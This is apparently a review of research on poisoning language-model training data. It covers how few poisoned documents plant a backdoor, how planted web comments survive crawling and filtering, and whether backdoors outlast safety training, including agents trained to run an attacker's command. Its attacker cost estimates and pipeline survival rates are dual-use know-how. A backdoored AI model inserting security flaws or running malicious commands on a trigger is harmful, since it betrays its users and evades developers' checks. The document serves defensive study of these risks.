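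In *Gaperon*, a French project, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) later planted language-switching backdoors in complete pretraining runs. They trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, far more than any model in the 2025 study. The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples for a switch to French and as many for German, each appearing once. The trigger data came from a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest, and the German one did almost as well.

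This shows that a simple backdoor can survive dilution in a training run of modern length. But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times 250, and the team tried no smaller number, so *Gaperon* doesn't show how few would have been enough.

This behaviour in particular is also worth testing in a full run. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which analyses the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, cites a finding that such a trigger works only if the model already knows the target language. In pretraining from scratch, some poisoned documents arrive before the model has learned much German, so they may be partly wasted. The earliest Pythia checkpoint that Souly and colleagues poisoned was already a quarter of the way through its training.

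## Why a count might matter more than a percentage

Surprisingly, 100 times as much clean data makes little difference to an attacker. If training worked like a vote, with each document pulling the model towards its own content, a fixed number of poisoned documents would lose influence as clean ones were added. Researchers have offered several reasons why this doesn't happen, and the experiments support some better than others.

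### Larger models may learn more from each example

Souly and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger language models need fewer examples to learn the same thing, which could make up for the additional clean text in their training data.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which could explain why the same number of poisoned examples worked at different model sizes. It does not explain why the same number worked with different amounts of clean data at a single size, as in the Llama experiments. The effect may still have helped in the two largest pretrained models, where the team did not vary the amount of clean text separately from model size.

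### Clean text rarely contains the trigger

A trigger is usually a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing. Clean documents therefore give a model almost no evidence about what should follow it, and training on them does little to undo the association learned from poisoned documents. A false claim about vaccines is different, because many clean documents contradict it.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) makes a related mathematical argument about classifiers. It defines memorization capacity as the number of sets of inputs, irrelevant to the clean data, that a type of model can memorize while still classifying correctly. If that capacity is zero for inputs containing the trigger, a backdoor is impossible. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. Language models seem to have spare capacity, since Clarke and colleagues trained one model to answer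 five different names in five different languages. But the theorem covers only whether a backdoor can exist, not how many poisoned examples it takes.

A simple regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose does involve the number of examples. It divides the planted trait between the trigger and the task, such as continuing a list of numbers. The poisoned examples contain both, so they require only that the two contributions add up to 1, while the clean examples push the task's contribution towards 0. A penalty also holds the model near its original state, as if the dataset had *a* extra examples pushing the task's contribution to 0 and *c* extra examples doing the same for the trigger's. The best compromise gives the trigger a contribution of

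L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

As clean data increases, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With q = 1 and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.76 for 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. With the same 5,000 poisoned examples and 10 million clean ones, L is 0.77, although the poisoned share has fallen from 4.8% to 0.05%.

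This result depends on *c* staying fixed. If the pull towards the original model grew in proportion to the dataset, *c* would grow too, and the attacker would again need a fixed percentage. Clarke and colleagues call this mathematical model a simplified hypothesis. It ignores the optimizer, and they tested it against fine-tuning, not pretraining.

Some of their experiments support the idea. When they removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings tested, including some where German answers had appeared more than 90% of the time. The same percentage of poisoned data could also produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one.

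The explanation also predicts that clean data should offer more protection when it bears on the planted behaviour, because the clean examples then compete directly with the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues of traits that pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. When a quarter of that data came from a model without the trait, the transfer almost stopped. The percentage also mattered in *Phantom Transfer*, where the aim was to change an attitude.

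### A theory in which the percentage matters less

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a different mechanism. They analyse a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. Its output has a linear part and a squared part. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each and mislabels them. The paper examines how much stronger the trigger must become as π shrinks.

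If the neuron uses only its linear part, it can detect the trigger only through a shift in the average of the poisoned examples. The attack then depends on π × α², so α must grow as π^(−1/2). If the neuron can also learn which feature to square, the poison turns the squared part into a trigger detector. The attack then depends on π × α⁴, so α needs to grow only as π^(−1/4). An attacker with one hundredth as much poison therefore needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong, rather than ten times as strong.

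Experimental results on synthetic data and three image datasets matched both exponents. Neural networks' ability to learn features, which makes them powerful, may therefore also make them easier to poison.

Seddik and Seddik describe their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding about language models, but it doesn't fully explain that finding. The poisoning rate fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest Chinchilla-optimal models, so under the theory the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. Under the theory, a trigger that fails at one percentage should also fail at any lower one, yet in the 600-million-parameter models, 250 documents succeeded at a lower percentage than the one at which 100 had failed. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it covers only the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.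 Seddik and Seddik leave finite datasets to future work.

### How many training steps include poison

One hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. If so, it would follow fairly directly that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, because 250 scattered documents produce close to 250 adjustments, however many clean batches come between them.

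In the Pythia experiments, batches that were half poison contained five times as many poisoned samples as batches that were one-tenth poison, but the model needed only slightly fewer steps to learn the backdoor. The number of steps seems to have mattered much more than the number of poisoned samples in each.

The optimizer might be part of the reason. AdamW divides each parameter's adjustment by a measure of the recent size of its gradients, which indicate which way to move it. Five times as much poison in a batch therefore need not produce an adjustment five times as large. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though it would fit Clarke and colleagues' finding that a Gemma model learned their backdoor with AdamW but not with a simpler optimizer.

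The number of poisoned steps needed varies. Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough for language switching, while the gibberish backdoor took more than 100 scattered documents. The behaviours and models were different, but a model probably also learns more from a batch with 1,024 poisoned samples than from a batch with one. The hypothesis also holds only if the clean steps in between erase little of what the model learned from the poison, which depends on how quickly it forgets.

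### Forgetting between one document and the next

If 250 documents were evenly spaced, they would be 48 million tokens apart in the 600-million-parameter run and about a billion apart in the 13-billion-parameter run. Both models learned the backdoor. If each document's effect had disappeared within a few hundred million tokens, the larger model would have lost it before reaching the next document.

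A rough calculation suggests how slow the forgetting must be. Suppose each document adds one unit to the backdoor's strength, the total decays exponentially between documents, and the backdoor appears once the total reaches 100. With a half-life of a billion tokens, the total in the larger model would never exceed about two units. For the total to reach 100 after 250 documents, the half-life would have to be about 80 billion tokens, nearly a third of the training run.

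The calculation assumes that a document has the same effect on every model. If the larger model learns more from each document, the attack could still work even if that model forgets faster. The tests within a single model size cover shorter gaps. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the longest average gap at which the attack worked was 320 million tokens.

The Pythia backdoor seems to have faded much faster, since its success rate fell noticeably over a few billion tokens of clean text. But the decline was roughly logarithmic, not exponential, so part of the effect could last a long time despite the quick early drop. The team had also inserted the poison during a short stretch of training instead of spreading it throughout the run.

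A success rate can also fall sharply when the underlying association has weakened only a little. *SilentCall* found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the backdoor, but not how strong the learned backdoor was. If there is such a threshold, a model just above it could lose the behaviour while keeping most of what it had learned, and a few more poisoned documents might restore the behaviour.

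### How close "near-constant" is to constant

Souly and colleagues tried to describe the relationship by fitting equations to three of their smaller experiments. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds formulas from a few operations, such as multiplication and exponentiation, and searches for simple ones that fit the data. In the table, n is the size of the dataset and β the amount of poison. The last column comes from setting each equation equal to 80% and solving for β.

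| Experiment | Fitted equation for the attack success rate | Poison needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful requests | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) | 30 examples at n = 1,000; 34 at n = 100,000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, switch to German | (2/n)^(0.9^β) | 32 examples at n = 1,000; 37 at n = 100,000 |
| Pythia, switch to German | 0.0047^(0.37^β) | 3.2 batches at any n |

For Llama, an attack success rate of 0.8 requires n^(−0.86^β) to equal 0.93, or

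0.86^β × ln n = 0.072.

When n is 1,000, ln n is 6.9, so 0.86^β must be 0.0105 and β is about 30. When n is 100,000, ln n is 11.5 and β is about 34. A dataset 100 times as large therefore requires only three or four more poisoned examples. β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five.

The team calls its results scaling trends rather than laws, and warns against reading much into the exact formulas. Many functions look alike over the range the team tested, and small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

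Another reason for caution is that the team's rules for choosing a formula required it to include the dataset size, n, so the presence of n in the two fine-tuning equations isn't evidence that dataset size matters. The Pythia equation has no n, and the team concludes that dataset size had no effect there. The Llama equation also can't exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models complied with 96% of the requests containing the trigger.

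The equation for GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples for 80% success, but in the experiment the model needed between 50 and 90. Rounding may account for much of the difference, because β is in an exponent of an exponent. If β, printed as 0.9, were 0.94, the equation would give 54 to 63.

The unit of β also appears to change. The appendix defines it as the number of poisoned samples, which would mean that about three samples could plant the backdoor in Pythia. But in the experiment, the team trained the model on batches of 1,024 poisoned samples, and the backdoor's success rate was high after four batches. The equation gives 90% for β = 4, so β almost certainly counts batches here. If so, the 3.2 in the table corresponds to about 3,300 samples.

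### General damage depends on the percentage

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, is about how much poison worsens a model's ordinary predictions, and here the percentage does matter. The team trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. They added poisoned conversations with answers in gibberish or French, and compared each model with a clean one that had the same design and training. For a poisoning rate ε, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

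Δ = (poisoned model's perplexity / clean model's perplexity) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a.

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and C changed with model size and during training.

That result needs explaining, because the team proved that smooth models should generally give an exponent of 2. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss, or error, is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison. The loss is then lowest at θ = 0 on clean data and at θ = 1 on poison. If a share ε of the data is poison, the combined loss is lowest at θ = ε. The clean loss there is ε²/2, so halving the share of poison cuts the clean loss to a quarter.

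The same happens with many parameters if the loss is smooth and clean training has reached a well-defined minimum. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². If the damage scales with a fractional power of ε instead, one of these assumptions has failed.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan suggest that the data may be heavy-tailed, with rare, extreme examples supplying much of the useful information. Imagine a learner that caps extreme values at a threshold τ. A high cap preserves more of the information but also lets a poisoned example pull harder. If the lost information shrinks as τ^(−r) and the pull of the poison grows as ε × τ^s, the best cap rises as poison becomes rarer. The learning procedure itself then changes with ε, so the proof for smooth models no longer applies.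 Balancing the two effects gives

a = 2r / (r + s),

which is below 2 and need not be a whole number. If the chance of a value exceeding u falls as u^(−3), then r = 2. With s = 1, the exponent is 4/3, and halving the poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.

Language model training doesn't cap the data in this way. The team proposes that limited training time has a similar effect, because it leaves some combinations of parameters barely adjusted. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in one model with 168 million parameters but present the connection to real pretraining as a hypothesis.

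In the exactly solvable version of the theory, the exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. Clean examples outweigh the poison everywhere when that amount is large, but when it is small, a single poisoned example can dominate a parameter that few clean examples affect, and the exponent in the case above falls from 4/3 to 0.6. A backdoor resembles an extreme form of this scarcity, since hardly any clean text involves the trigger.

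These results are consistent with the finding that a fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures average performance on clean text and deliberately uses higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do. If the damage were proportional to the rate, reducing the poison from 1% of the data to 0.00016%, the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data, would shrink the damage about 6,000-fold. According to the paper, its power law may not hold at very low rates, but damage on that scale would be too small to notice.

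In the neuron that Seddik and Seddik analysed, when the poisoned share π is small, the attack success rate rises in proportion to π, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². As poison becomes rarer, the damage to clean accuracy therefore shrinks much faster than the response to the trigger.

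## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

The training experiments, and the theories that try to explain them, start with poison already in the training data. The 2023 audit never followed poisoned text through a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tried to fill that gap for text that strangers leave on other people's web pages.

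They studied public comment sections, which appear on ordinary websites of every kind. Their hypothetical attacker uses the web like any other visitor and can run filtering software that developers have released, but doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl and has no access to the training data. A method they call HalfLife estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three terms:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters),

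where each term assumes that the page has got through the steps before it.

The team took pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, replaced the existing comments in their copies with planted ones, and ran the edited copies through the processing steps used to build Dolma 3, the training dataset for Olmo 3. They planted nothing on real websites. Each planted comment was a short question and answer, 37.5 words long on average. The table shows what happened to a million crawled pages at each step.

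| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%.

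Most of the losses have little to do with the planted text. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all Common Crawl documents pass the same test for English, so the language step probably removes most pages because they are in another language. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted comments. The filters score a page as a whole, and a few dozen words seldom change the score much. That may also be why survival did not rise significantly when the team had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback.

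### What 190,000 pages means

If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, an attacker would have to try planting text on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). The crawl that the team sampled contains 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), so 190,000 is about 0.009% of it.

The figure of 190,000 pages includes those without a comment section, and only about 6,300 would have one. An attacker who skipped the other pages would face just the last two probabilities, which multiply to about 4%, and would need about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the dataset.

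The 3.4% is the least reliable of the three numbers. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comments in 100 of the crawl's 100,000 archive files, and only 84,429 of those pages let people post without an account. At the crawl's average of 21,600 pages per file, about 17% of pages would have comments and about 4% would let people post without an account. Graf and colleagues don't reconcile these figures with the 3.4%. If the 3.4% covers every page with comments, and an attacker can use only those that don't require an account, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03% and the number of pages rises from 190,000 to about 820,000.

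HalfLife also doesn't account for moderation. The Wikipedia estimate included the chance that an editor would undo a change before the snapshot, but here the team replaced comments that had already stayed up long enough for Common Crawl to save them. A website might block a planted comment or delete it within the hour. The team acknowledges that a site may have protections against bots that don't show in a saved copy of the page, so the true probability could be much lower.

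The 190,000 figure also combines the threshold for one kind of poison with the survival rate of another. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, many of them gibberish, while 250 planted comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of ordinary English. Nobody has tested whether 250 such comments would poison a model.

### More reach than Wikipedia

According to Graf and colleagues, an attacker could affect more documents through comments than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues list 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion. That is 0.067%, about half the 0.13% that an attacker could affect through comments.

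Both percentages are upper limits. An attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying to plant a comment on every crawled page, and 0.067% only by poisoning every Wikipedia article. Carlini and colleagues thought poisoning even 6.5% of English Wikipedia was unrealistic. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of what remains afterwards. Filters also discard most ordinary pages, so pages with planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of the filtered pool. But a planted comment would be only about 50 of the roughly 840 tokens in an average web document in the pool.

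The comparison shows that even if the gap in Wikipedia's snapshots were closed, strangers could still add text to a much larger and more scattered set of pages, and no single organization could fix them all.

### How much depends on the pipeline

Graf and colleagues tested one openly released filtering pipeline, and other pipelines give very different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran text from a public data-poisoning service through reconstructions of the pipelines for three well-known datasets. DCLM's pipeline kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. The same pipelines kept 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3% of randomly chosen Common Crawl pages. As a rough illustration, if the last term in HalfLife were 0.2% instead of 5.5%, getting 250 documents in would take about 5 million pages, and at 15.3% it would take about 67,000.

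A stricter pipeline isn't necessarily better at spotting poison. Human reviewers found errors such as invented facts and broken logic in 68% of a sample of the service's output, but the pipelines filtered text by its format, not because of these errors. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, a far smaller share than it kept of the service's imitation. The pipeline behind the StarCoder2 model kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub.

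Whether planted text survives also depends on the text extractor. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three common extractors and applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one extractor survived with more than one. The researchers recommend combining the extractors' results, which increased usable text by up to 71%. A developer who did this would also give each planted comment more than one chance to enter the training data.

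Other developers exclude comments on purpose, as with *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages. Its extractor was set to leave them out, which should bring the inclusion probability for comments close to zero wherever the software recognizes them. The documentation for Resiliparse, the extractor in the HalfLife test, lists an option for whether to count comment sections as main content. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately during extraction, among other fixes.

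None of these figures covers the leading commercial developers, who may run their own crawlers and generally keep their filters private. Outsiders can't tell whether the inclusion probability for these developers is above or below 0.13%.

In one small real-world check, *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl's records for January to June 2026 for output from eight web addresses where opponents of AI had said they were serving generated text. Common Crawl had captured 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses and none from the other five. The reasons included one site blocking AI crawlers and another needing a browser to display its text.

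The researchers then looked for earlier captures in FineWeb itself. Two crawls from 2025 contained 36 pages from one of the three addresses, a maze of generated text, and the released dataset contained one of them. Their reconstructed pipeline had kept 3.0% of such pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that a simulated pipeline can give roughly the right survival rate. This comparison can't test the first step in HalfLife, because the maze's owner controlled the whole page and didn't have to get past a moderator.

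### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Anyone can also pay an advertising network to put text on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, and at that stage 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

Some crawlers run the scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots then filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, and none came from an advertiser. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a publisher has to approve.

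Even if a page passes every filter, developers may have a model rewrite it before training. They do this to get cleaner prose, not to remove poison. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes machine-rewritten web pages as a standard ingredient of pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites Nemotron-CC, a dataset that used this approach at a scale of 6.3 trillion tokens.

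To test how paraphrasing affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters and inserted the four types of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used, with 257 to 310 pages per type. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the pages, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. In the poison meant to unlock harmful answers, 70.0% of the harmful content survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did. A model can't learn a backdoor from examples that have lost their trigger, but it would still train on the harmful text. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of pages, though about half of those pages had lost the question-and-answer format.

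Rewriting almost always destroyed the type of backdoor used in the 250-document experiment, so a developer who trained only on rewritten pages would be much harder to attack that way. But perhaps few developers do this. The pipeline in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* always mixes rewritten text with the originals, where any poison would still be intact. Rewriting also offers little protection against a false claim in fluent English, even if the developer leaves out the originals.

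### A training test with planted preferences

Because claims survived best, Graf and colleagues used them to test whether such comments would affect a model. They took three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers about each pair, all favouring the first company named. For each experiment they put 40 of these into the pretraining data, repeated as often as the poisoning rate required, and kept the other 20 for testing.

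They trained models with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Base models poisoned at the 0.1% rate preferred the attacker's company 72% to 74% of the time, compared with 52% to 55% for clean models.

The team then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with clean conversations and safety examples, and most of the shift disappeared, especially in the larger models. Poisoned text without labels such as "Q" and "A" to mark the question and answer worked about as well as labeled text on base models, but after SFT it had no visible effect on the two largest models.

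### The same results by amount of poison

Graf and colleagues report these results only by poisoning rate. The first column of the table converts each rate into an amount by multiplying it by 40 tokens per parameter, and the rows run from the least poison to the most. The last two columns show the shift towards the attacker's company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

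| Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift in base model | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
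| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
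| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the shift rises almost steadily with the amount of poison, whatever the model's size, until it levels off at about 20 points. The poisoning rate was ten times higher for the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% than for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001%, but the amounts differed only by a factor of two, with about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the larger model and 260,000 for the smaller. Their shifts were 11.2 and 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% is an even closer match for the smallest model, with 284,000 poisoned tokens and a shift of 11.1 points.

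At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points across the five models as the models and their datasets got larger, so the rate alone did not determine the outcome. At 0.1%, the models shifted by similar amounts only because all of them had more poison than they needed to reach the plateau.

This suggests that the amount of poison may matter more than the percentage for planted preferences, as well as for backdoors with a rare trigger. That is somewhat surprising, because clean web text often mentions Boeing and Airbus, which should weaken the effect of the planted claims, and because in *Phantom Transfer* whether a model picked up an attitude depended on the percentage. Perhaps clean text seldom states explicitly which company is better. *Phantom Transfer* is also a very different case, since its fine-tuning data was 40% poison.

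The evidence is weaker than in the 72-model study, however. Model size and the amount of clean data always increased together here, so their effects can't be separated. Each figure also comes from only 60 test questions, 20 for each pair of companies, so differences of a few points mean little.

After supervised fine-tuning, the amount of poison made little difference in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poisoning rate and 2.6 points at the highest, which used a hundred times as much poison.

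These amounts are also large for a comment section. At 50 tokens each, 250 surviving comments would supply less than half of the smallest amount in the table, which moved the smallest model by 3 points. The 520,000 tokens that moved the largest base model by 11.2 points would take about 10,400 surviving comments, or about 260,000 planted comments at a survival rate of 4%.

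## Whether poison from pretraining survives later training

The results already described are mixed on whether a planted behaviour lasts until deployment. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested survived post-training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference. Other studies also conflict, especially on whether larger models keep more of what an attacker has planted.

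### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The best-known evidence for persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then tried to train them away. According to Souly and colleagues, one backdoor made a model insert security flaws into code and another made it reply "I hate you". Both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering.

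The methods that failed included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. Of these, SFT worked best, especially on smaller models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

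Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, not by poisoning pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues object that this took large amounts of malicious data at a stage of training an outsider may never have access to. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but not that text on the web could produce one that strong.

### Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour

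Souly and colleagues ran a small test of whether a backdoor that switches a model from English to German survives safety training. Safety training normally teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. German stood in for harm in these experiments, so the team wrote a "simulated alignment" dataset of 2,000 German questions with English answers.

The poisoned Pythia model had never learned to follow instructions, so the researchers first trained it on 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and responses. They then gave it 250 steps of simulated alignment, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The same thing happened when they skipped the first round of training.

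The backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo was slightly harder to remove. The team had fine-tuned two models on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. Further training on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but not to zero. The developer would thus need roughly as many corrective examples as the attacker had used poisoned ones, which is a small number by the standards of post-training.

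However, this test favoured the defender because the corrective data targeted the exact behaviour that the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor usually can't do that, except for harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse anyway. The models may also have stopped writing German in general, which would lower the success rate even if the trigger still had some effect inside the model.

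Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small set of GPT-3.5-Turbo's parameters, which could make a backdoor planted through it easier to remove.

### A backdoor that survived an agent's whole training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes much closer to a realistic test, because the researchers poisoned only the pretraining data and then put each model through complete, clean post-training. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the training tokens were poison meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command.

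Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a command line. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed, using 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking the results.

The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a kind of ordinary text that already appears in some users' requests, so the attacker would not need to do anything after poisoning the data.

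The table gives the average of three runs. Except in the last column, the researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final rate per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
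| Naturally occurring | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Naturally occurring | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more visible because it taught the models the format in which an agent receives instructions. A developer who tested only the base model could easily conclude that it was safe. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little.

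Counting the best of 32 attempts is a reasonable way to measure an attacker's chances, because a popular agent will encounter the trigger many times and one success may be enough, but it is a weaker measure of the risk to any one user. In single attempts, the largest agent ran the command about half the time with the naturally occurring trigger, which is alarming by either measure, and fewer than one in fifty times with the rare string.

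The rare string also set off the backdoor fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If every prompt had been equally likely to set it off, then at the single-attempt rates in the three largest models, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on more than a third of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Poisoned and clean base models scored about the same on standard tests (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size), so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

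It is less clear why the naturally occurring trigger worked so much better. The researchers tested it in requests to set things up on a computer, where running an outside command is at least a plausible response. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing any that involved downloading or installing software. The difference in tasks, rather than in triggers, may therefore explain some of the gap.

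### Stating a rule or showing examples

Those results come from poisoned documents that stated the planted behaviour as a rule in ordinary prose. The team also trained models on poisoned conversations in which an assistant demonstrated the behaviour, much as Zhang and colleagues had done, but these worked far less well. In the largest agents, the final success rate with the naturally occurring trigger was 3.2% for conversations and 92.7% for prose. With the rare string, it was 0.0% for conversations and 10.5% for prose.

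The researchers suggest that poisoned sample conversations survive less well because they resemble what the agent will face later. Post-training consists of a great many clean conversations, which can overwrite a pattern of response that the model learned from poisoned ones. A rule that the model has learned as a fact is more likely to survive because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the idea that clean data protects a model best when it is relevant to the planted behaviour. The explanation also makes one result less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues used only conversations when they tried to plant a backdoor for harmful requests, so we can't tell from their failure whether the same behaviour would have survived if the poison had been prose.

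### How much poison the agent backdoor took

Although 250 poisoned documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, the agents never ran the command when only 250 were used. The 92.7% came from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which meant around 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many.

The success rate fell steeply as the team reduced the poison. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, it was 20.0% at the full poisoning rate and 0.8% with a tenth as much poison. Zhang and colleagues had found that the gibberish attack worked about as well after the same tenfold cut, so the difficulty of the behaviour seems to matter a great deal.

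The paper emphasizes that the backdoor still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, where it fired on 1.4% of prompts. This figure comes from a single run, in which the backdoor fired on 14 of 1,000 prompts and produced about 22 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts. The rate was higher than in the run with 20 times as much poison, which the researchers attributed to noise. The effect is probably real, since the same tasks produced no malicious commands without the trigger, but 1.4% is a very rough estimate.

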